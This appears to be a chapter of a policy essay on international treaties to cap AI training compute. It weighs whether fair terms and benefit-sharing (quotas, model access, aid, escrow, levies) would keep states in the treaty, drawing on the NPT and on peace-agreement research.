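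All five recognised nuclear powers still have arsenals nearly six decades after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, although the United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads. Fairness in the distribution of weapons therefore cannot explain why countries without them have stayed in the treaty. But most countries have more to fear from a nuclear-armed neighbour than to gain from a bomb of their own, so a neighbour's promise not to build one can be worth having even if the United States makes no such promise. Argentina and Brazil long rejected the NPT as discriminatory, while each worried about the other's nuclear programme. They began inspecting each other's facilities in the early 1990s, and both joined the treaty later that decade.

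Security guarantees and coercion have both kept states in the NPT, sometimes together. South Korea, where American troops were stationed to protect it, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. It ratified the treaty in 1975, after the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. Coercion has a poorer record against governments without such a protector. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Iran was still a member in May 2026, after the attacks on its facilities, but its dispute with the United States had just helped to wreck the treaty's review conference.

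The technology also helped, because producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium is still slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect. A resentful government therefore usually needs years of preparation before it can leave and be better off. The treaty's age probably helps too, since, as Franck argues, old rules become hard to overturn. The NPT seems to have lasted because its members gain from one another's restraint, some have powerful protectors, and leaving is difficult. The promises of disarmament and peaceful technology made the terms easier to defend at home, but there is little sign that they were enough by themselves to hold the treaty together.

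### Measuring justice in peace agreements

Two treaties cannot show how much justice usually matters, so larger samples are worth examining. Druckman and Albin, in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* (2011), studied 16 agreements meant to end civil wars, from Zimbabwe's in 1980 to Sierra Leone's in 1996. They looked for four principles in each text:

- equality, or giving the parties the same
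- proportionality, or giving shares that reflect differences such as group size
- compensation for past damage
- need, meaning basic requirements such as food and housing

Two coders independently scored each principle from 0 (absent) to 2 (the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it). A principle could count even if the text never named it. The coders' totals correlated at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The statistical analysis measured durability using an earlier study's ratings of each agreement as a failure, a partial success or a success.

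Druckman and Albin found that peace agreements with higher justice scores tended to be more durable, with a correlation of 0.56. Durability had a stronger correlation, −0.65, with how hard the war was to end, for instance because a neighbouring state was hostile or fighters could sell diamonds. After controlling for this difficulty, they found a correlation of 0.46 between justice and durability.

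Equality accounted for nearly all of this. It correlated with durability at 0.76, while the other three principles correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. The four agreements with the highest equality score, in Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia and Zimbabwe, all received the top durability rating. Sierra Leone's agreement, which scored high on compensation and need but zero on equality, failed.

Druckman and Albin made two adjustments that favoured their hypothesis. They dropped Rwanda's agreement, which scored well on justice and then collapsed, because an embattled president had signed it under pressure and its principles meant nothing in practice. They also lowered El Salvador's rating from success to partial success because the promised economic and social reforms never happened. Both decisions are defensible, but reversing them using the published scores reduces the overall correlation from 0.56 to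 about 0.40, while the correlation for equality remains about 0.73. The evidence for equality is therefore much stronger than the evidence for justice in general. Rwanda's case also suggests that including principles of justice in an agreement does little to make it last if one side never meant them.

Even so, equality may not have caused the agreements to last. Parties that already trust each other may find it easier to write equal terms and to keep them. A government that expects an agreement to fail may not bother to bargain for fair terms. Druckman and Wagner (2016), in a review of research on justice in negotiation, describe several precautions against such errors: coding justice and outcomes from different material, establishing which came first, and drawing representative samples. These steps make biased coding less likely, but they cannot remove the effect of trust that existed before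 the talks.

The sample also leaves out negotiations that never produced an agreement. If demands for equality cause half of all talks to fail, and the agreements that do get signed are unusually durable, a study of signed agreements will overstate the benefits of equality. Posner and Weisbach worry mainly about the talks that fail, so this research cannot resolve their concern.

Later studies extend the result but do not settle these questions. In *Equality Matters*, Albin and Druckman (2012) found that fair procedures in the talks were strongly associated with equal terms, and that equal terms were associated with durability whether or not the parties had similar power. In *Justice Matters*, Druckman and Wagner (2019) expanded the sample to fifty peace agreements, which does more to address the small number of cases than to establish causation.

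Albin and Druckman's study of arms control, *Bargaining over Weapons*, is closer in subject to a compute treaty, but it measures how effective the negotiations were, not how long the agreements lasted. It covers ten bilateral and ten multilateral negotiations. In the bilateral talks, fair procedures were strongly related to effectiveness, though half of the cases produced most of the effect. In the multilateral talks, fair procedures had little effect, but distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements. With only ten cases of each kind, this is no more than a loose suggestion that Washington and Beijing should pay particular attention to how they treat each other in the talks, and that the division of benefits will matter more once other countries join.

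If the finding about equality carries over to a compute treaty, money alone may not keep members in it. Payments to poorer states would count as compensation or need, which had almost no relationship with durability in the civil war cases. An equal per-run ceiling, equal rules on inspection and an equal right to apply for exceptions would be closer to equality, which did have a relationship with durability. But equal status may matter less between Kenya and the United States than between former enemies in a civil war, who have to share one country and often one government.

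### Consent gains value as compute gets cheaper

Japan could leave the naval treaty because it could build battleships, whereas most NPT members would find it much harder to build a bomb. At first, a compute cap would resemble the NPT in this respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. States with no other source of chips would have a strong reason to accept even unfair terms.

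Belfield also says that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were already halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is close to the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues adopt. Both estimates predate Amodei's warning that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, so algorithms may now be improving faster.

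Suppose that a dangerous training run today would need 100,000 H100s for several months. The number of H100-equivalents needed for a run of the same length would then fall as follows:

| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 30,500 | 12,500 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 9,300 | 1,600 | 130 |
| 6 | 2,800 | 200 | 5 |

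On the middle estimate, the run would need only 1,600 after four years, far too few for satellites to detect reliably. Restrictions on research could slow the fall, but they would also need enforcement in every country with capable programmers.

Better chips reduce the cost further. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3.1 billion and 1,600 cost about $50 million. If the price of computing power also fell by 30% a year, the smaller cluster would cost about $12 million after four years, which many governments and some universities could pay.

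At first, Indonesia could not train a dangerous model without chips that the leading powers control. Four years later, the chips it had acquired for lawful purposes might be enough. Refusing to sell it more would no longer prevent a dangerous training run, and inspectors would need Indonesian officials to let them in, report suspicious purchases and prosecute offenders. The leading powers would then need Indonesia's consent much more than they did when they wrote the terms. Generous terms can make enforcement harder still, because a guaranteed minimum of 1,000 H100s for every country would come close to the number needed for a dangerous run. A treaty that distributes chips will therefore need more inspectors in more places.

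Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. They also expect that a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress AI projects outside the agreement. They may be right, and the threat of being cut off could become stronger over time, because a country that relies on foreign AI to run its hospitals and ports has more to lose than one that barely uses it. But this threat works best on governments that care about those services, and a single government that doesn't, or a company that its government fails to notice, can cause a cap to fail. Inspectors who depend on local help will also learn less from officials who resent the treaty.

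Fair terms are probably more valuable to a compute treaty than they have been to the NPT. The NPT could survive much resentment because building a bomb remained difficult. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, more resentful states will be able to build one each year. Fair terms will not win over every government, and they would not have satisfied Japan's navy in 1934, but they could reduce the number of governments that the leading powers have to watch or threaten.

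### Whether a short treaty needs to last

Someone who wants a cap only for long enough to make AI safe can object that the treaty doesn't need to last any longer than that. The naval treaty restrained the building of battleships for more than a decade, though it is often remembered as a failure. The open revolt against it came eight years after it was signed, and Japan gave notice after nearly thirteen. If researchers need five years to learn how to control advanced AI, an unfair treaty that would collapse in its tenth year is good enough, and better than a fair treaty that took three more years to negotiate.

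This is a strong argument for starting quickly, but it depends on knowing how long the cap will be needed. Scher and colleagues say that a halt might have to last for decades. Outsiders could matter within five years, because on the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, a training run that now needs 100,000 H100s would then need about 550. Grievances in the Japanese navy took eight years to break out. Similar grievances would have to be dealt with sooner under a compute cap, because the means of breaking it would spread faster.

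A known end date also gives members a reason to stockpile chips and keep promising algorithms secret, so that they are ready to race when the treaty expires. If the safety problem were still unsolved, the leaders would have to ask for an extension from states that had become more able to refuse. Those states would have reason to be wary, because in 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made that 25-year treaty permanent and kept its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. If an emergency cap has unequal terms, its members could agree at the start that any extension will require new terms, including for countries that could not have stopped the first version.

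## Whether sharing can happen outside the cap

Poorer countries could accept an unequal cap more easily if they gained from AI in some other way. Isolationists think it sensible for the treaty to prevent catastrophe while governments help the poor through other programmes. Their critics reply, as Farber did to Posner and Weisbach, that those programmes may never start, or may start and later stop.

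### Where to put the sharing

Suppose negotiators want Kenya to benefit from AI under a cap. They could make the cap itself give Kenya a quota of the world's permitted chips. They could add a separate article to the same treaty that obliges the United States and China to give Kenya money or access to their models, much as the ozone treaty's members added the Multilateral Fund. Or they could leave such help to aid budgets, development banks and companies, outside the treaty.

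These arrangements differ most when a government fails to deliver. A quota is a permission, so Kenya would still have to buy the chips and find the electricity, but it would not depend on another government's payments. If the treaty promises access and the United States withholds it, Kenya can complain of a breach, and other members have grounds to withhold something in return. If Congress ends a separate aid programme, Kenya loses just as much, but nobody has broken the treaty.

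Whether a benefit lies outside the cap depends on what the treaty limits. A limit on compute per training run does not cover chips that only run existing models, so the leaders could supply any number of them. If the treaty limits the world's total number of chips, every chip sent to Nairobi counts against someone's quota, even if it is never used for training. Only money, expertise and access to models that the leaders run on their own chips would then fall outside the cap.

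### Why access costs less than a quota

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the two sides' relative power much as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Access to an existing model is mostly benefit-sharing. Kenyan doctors could use an American model to read X-rays without learning how to build one, and the American provider could monitor their use, offer an older version or switch the service off. If Kenya trained its own model under a larger quota, nobody could take back what its engineers had learned. The new model might also be dangerous in ways no inspector had found yet, whereas an existing model has at least been in use for some time.

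Giving Kenya chips to run models falls somewhere between the two, because the same chips can also train them. The essay suggests supplying compute that can only be used to run existing models. The MIRI agreement would already require inspectors to determine whether each large cluster was running models or training them, so the inspections needed for a cap would also make it safer to give chips away.

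Access to a foreign model is precarious for the recipient because it can be withdrawn. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a country might rebuild its public services around such a model, only for the provider to demand political concessions for continued access. If the provider withdraws, the country may be worse off than if it had never relied on the model. According to the paper's notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their main services in January 2025. Governments can also interrupt access, as Washington did with two Anthropic models in 2026. A cap would deepen this dependence because a country that lost access could not lawfully train a replacement above the cap.

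Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are much harder to take away. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the many already public. Kenya would still need chips to run them. Under the agreement they propose, a technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A Kenyan company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the prohibited level, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. These rules may be necessary for safety, but they give the two governments a great deal of control over AI that the treaty permits.

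Access is also a poor substitute for equality when the other party is China. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that China might not stop its most advanced work in return for ordinary benefits, because it would fear that the United States could break the agreement and keep the technology. Dennis and colleagues add that giving technology to a rival that is behind could improve its chances and so encourage it to race. Sharing outside the cap therefore addresses Kenya's complaint much better than China's.

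### What the AI proposals promise

A treaty can offer a benefit as an inducement, as compensation, or as a matter of justice. An inducement goes to a state because its membership is useful, so a state that refuses to join gets nothing. Compensation makes up for a loss that the cap causes, so it should rise and fall with that loss. Justice requires a benefit if states would owe it even to a country whose refusal to join made no difference to the treaty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a simple argument from justice, that everyone in the world bears some of the risk from AI and so should share the benefits. It also notes that many agreements are closer to deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, users in effect pay for genetic resources.

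Several AI proposals, including the treaty drafts already described, contain provisions of these kinds. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, proposes a joint international AI project under a treaty. In "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members regulate AI at home and share its benefits. The wording of "Chips for Peace" below comes from *Sharing the AI Windfall*.

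| Provision | Operative wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Article VII | Members "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to spread AI's benefits globally | Justice |
| Scher and colleagues, preamble | Members are "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems" | Inducement |
| Scher and colleagues, Article I | "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties" | Inducement, by exclusion |
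| Belfield, mandate of an AI agency | "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of frontier AI models" to peace, health and prosperity | Justice |
| Belfield, chip agreement | States without certified regulation "would not be allowed to import advanced chips" | Inducement, by exclusion |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | "distribute the benefits of AI research and development equitably among participating member states" | Inducement, in the language of justice |
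| "Chips for Peace" | Benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" | Compensation |

Miotti's clause covers the most people because it isn't limited to members, but it offers them the least. Members would have to cooperate on finding suitable measures, but the clause doesn't specify an amount, a deadline or a supplier. The benefits would also have to come from fairly small models, since the same draft bans the use of any model above 10²⁴ FLOP. One reader of the draft worried that the clause might make certain countries less likely to agree. The current wording probably wouldn't, because a government could sign it and give nothing. A clause that specified a dollar amount would deter more governments, but it would also be worth much more to Malawi.

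Scher and colleagues model the MIRI agreement's preamble on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they read as an invitation to join and share in the benefits, so the preamble may be meant to attract members even though it looks like a statement of principle. Article I has a safety purpose, since chips in an uninspected country could train a dangerous model, but it would also make staying outside very unattractive. The agreement commits its two leading members, the United States and China, to one payment, because they initially make up the Executive Council, which funds the regular budget. That money would pay for running the agreement, so it would spare Kenya a cost without giving it any AI.

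Belfield takes his agency's two tasks from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects nuclear technology and has 178 of the UN's 193 states as members. His agency would help countries with skills and compute infrastructure and check that they followed the rules. However, he wants the agency to promote safe frontier development rather than prevent it. Under a cap, its mandate to promote AI would have to be limited to models below the ceiling, and officials whose job included spreading AI might be slow to recommend lowering that ceiling.

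These proposals are far more definite about what weaker states must do than about what stronger states must give. Belfield's rule on chip imports specifies exactly what a government will lose by refusing, but no provision in the table states how much access Kenya will get, or from whom. This is understandable in early drafts that concentrate on safety, but it suggests that the benefits would be easy to neglect later.

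A country's reason for sharing benefits affects who receives them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI, though it acknowledges that sharing matters for other reasons too. A leading power has a selfish reason to keep providing benefits that secure cooperation, which may make them more dependable than charity. But it has no such reason to share with a country that will never have many chips, and it can stop sharing once a country's cooperation is no longer useful.

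Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. Their reasons include human rights, the luck of where people are born, and the shared human knowledge that every inventor draws on. This entitlement would not require Kenya to have a quota, since people can benefit from a model that somebody else trained. But it does conflict with using benefits to induce countries to join, because people in countries that refuse have the same claim to those benefits.

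Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that their argument from human rights is strong where people lack food or medicine but weakens as those needs are met. They also concede that most standard uses of AI may not yet be necessary to secure human rights. The human rights argument alone would therefore support medical models for Malawi much better than equal access to every commercial product.

### What happened to separate aid

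Recent foreign aid figures are discouraging for anyone who expects aid to make up for an unequal treaty. In April 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record. As a share of those countries' combined national income, it fell from 0.34% to 0.26%. In a June brief, the OECD (2026) put the drop at 23.3% and said this was worse than it had projected a year earlier. About three quarters of the decline came from the United States, according to RTÉ's *International development aid fell by a quarter in 2025* (2026).

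The UN has also had a formal target for decades, which asks developed countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. That would have come to about $469 billion in 2025. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries exceeded the target in 2023, and they expect this record to make poorer countries sceptical of promises about AI.

The share of national income given as aid fell by almost a quarter in one year, whereas Posner and Weisbach suppose that a country's altruism fund is a fixed share. The United States cut aid while it was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, so paying less through a treaty did not lead it to pay more elsewhere. The same political attitudes probably led to both decisions. Treaty concessions might still crowd out some aid, since the United States could have cut aid even further if it had also been paying for a treaty. But a poor country would be unwise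 to give up a claim under a treaty in return for aid that a donor can cut within a year.

A defender of separate aid can answer that AI may make rich countries so much richer that a smaller share of their income would still be more than they give now. If national income tripled and the share given as aid halved, aid would rise by 50%. Basic access would also cost little. Giving 100 countries 1,000 H100s each would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity, which is less than 2% of the aid given that year. Separate aid could easily cover this, but a treaty could also cover it without using much of the surplus. The low cost is therefore also a reason to guarantee the benefit in the treaty.

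Donors would then have to choose between sending chips and sending money. Dennis and colleagues think recipients may value money more, since a government can spend it on AI or on anything else. This agrees with Posner and Sunstein's objection to aid in kind. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology sometimes does better than conventional aid, which comes with conditions and distortions, and cite the spread of telephones in poor countries. But phones spread largely because companies sold them, so the example also supports Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that markets might spread AI's benefits without much help. Markets will not do this quickly everywhere. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh put the number of people without internet access at two billion, and a free model is of little use to them. For many countries, power lines and mobile masts would be better first transfers than chips.

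### Offers that come without a cap

China and the United States already make sharing AI part of their diplomacy. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents it as a way for developing countries to benefit from AI and help write the rules for it. Neither this proposal nor Xi Jinping's BRICS offer of an open-source AI network for developing countries includes a compute cap. Dennis and colleagues cite a $100 million partnership that the United States announced in 2024, and report that Trump administration officials want to spread American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets.

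The effect of such offers on a cap depends on their conditions. In the earlier worked example, the other countries would join for a share of 2 units of compute. Suppose China offers them AI access worth 3 units:

| Who gets the access | Smallest share the others would accept |
|---|---|
| Everyone, whether or not they join | 2 |
| Only countries that stay outside the treaty | 5 |
| Only countries that join | none |

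If every country gets the benefits shared outside the cap, whether or not it joins the treaty, the offer doesn't change its incentive to join. If countries would lose those benefits by joining, perhaps because the treaty restricts the models or chips involved, the offer gives them a reason to stay out. If only members get the benefits, countries would join even without a share of the compute.

Xi's offer seems closest to the neutral case, since he did not tie it to any position on a cap. Its indirect effects could help or hinder one. A network of Chinese models and data centres might later give China a convenient way to deliver benefits under a treaty, and open models would protect recipients from being cut off. But if many countries build up chips and expertise before any inspections begin, a cap will be harder to enforce. Competition for foreign users gives both powers another reason not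 to slow down.

The offers might not last under a treaty, either. While Washington and Beijing are competing for influence, Kenya can ask each of them for better terms. If they ran a cap together, they would have less reason to compete for Kenya's favour and could agree on how little to give. Offers that depend on their rivalry are therefore a weak substitute for an obligation in the treaty.

### Making the promises credible

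The leaders could still break a promise written into the treaty. Before it is signed, they may need other countries' agreement and will offer something for it. Once those countries have declared their chips and admitted inspectors, the leaders have what they wanted and can save money by not paying. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement whose members cannot shut down one another's AI development by technical means, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If reputation is their only reason to comply with the cap, it will hardly give them a stronger reason to pay Malawi.

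The temptation to stop paying would probably be strongest in the first years, before cheaper training made the leaders depend on local officials. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the possibility that a state with extremely advanced AI might become able to break almost any commitment with few consequences, which would leave others no reason to trust its promises. A working cap would prevent this by stopping any state from building such a system, so promises to share AI are more believable under a cap than in a race that one country expects to win.

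Escrow can strengthen a promise by having an outside party hold something valuable that the leaders lose if they default. Suppose they owe $3 billion a year for five years. Defaulting at once would save them $15 billion, so they would still be $9 billion ahead after losing a $6 billion deposit. Leaving aside interest and reputation, the deposit must at least equal the remaining debt, though it can shrink as they pay. The holder must also be beyond the leaders' control, since dollars in a New York bank would do little to bind Washington. Negotiators could protect access to a permitted model in a similar way by depositing a copy with the treaty's technical body, which would need excellent security and would release the copy to members if the provider cut them off.

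*Sharing the AI Windfall* also recommends small, reversible steps, so that each side can stop if the other does. This is hard to do with a cap, because a country that expelled inspectors over a missed payment would endanger everyone. Holding back something that only the leaders want would be safer. Finke expects members to raise the compute limit gradually as AI becomes safer to develop. They could agree that no increase will take effect while payments are overdue, so that a default keeps the cap tight instead of loosening it. The delay would put little pressure on a leader content with its existing models.

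The treaty needs a separate rule for withdrawal. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on how fast an outsider could build a large data centre, but that is very little time for a hospital system to replace the model it runs on. The treaty could require a departing member to keep providing access for two more years. A government leaving in anger might ignore this requirement, so it would work best with a deposit or a stored copy of the model.

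Automatic funding addresses a more ordinary danger, that legislatures lose interest. Belfield mentions a French proposal, from the official who led the 2025 Paris AI summit, for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. If chipmakers sold $300 billion of AI chips in a year, a 1% levy would raise $3 billion, about the price of the 100,000 chips. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body would already see every transfer, so it could collect the levy at the same time. A tight cap on chip production would reduce the revenue. A future Congress could also end the levy, but it would have to pass a new law to do so, whereas it can end an annual aid programme by leaving it out of the budget.

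Dennis and colleagues discuss a similar commitment, called the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers promise a share of any enormous profits before they have earned them. Developers give up little by promising at that stage, so they are more likely to agree but also more likely to regret it later. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a nonprofit, then moved to drop the cap to attract more investment. A public body that owned shares in AI companies would be better protected, because it would receive dividends without relying on the companies' generosity each year.

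The leaders could also deliver some of the benefits before asking anyone to sign. They could install chips for running permitted models, train technicians and release suitable open models while negotiations with other countries continued. Some recipients might take the chips and then refuse to join, but at about $31 million for each country's 1,000 H100s, the leaders could afford a few such losses.
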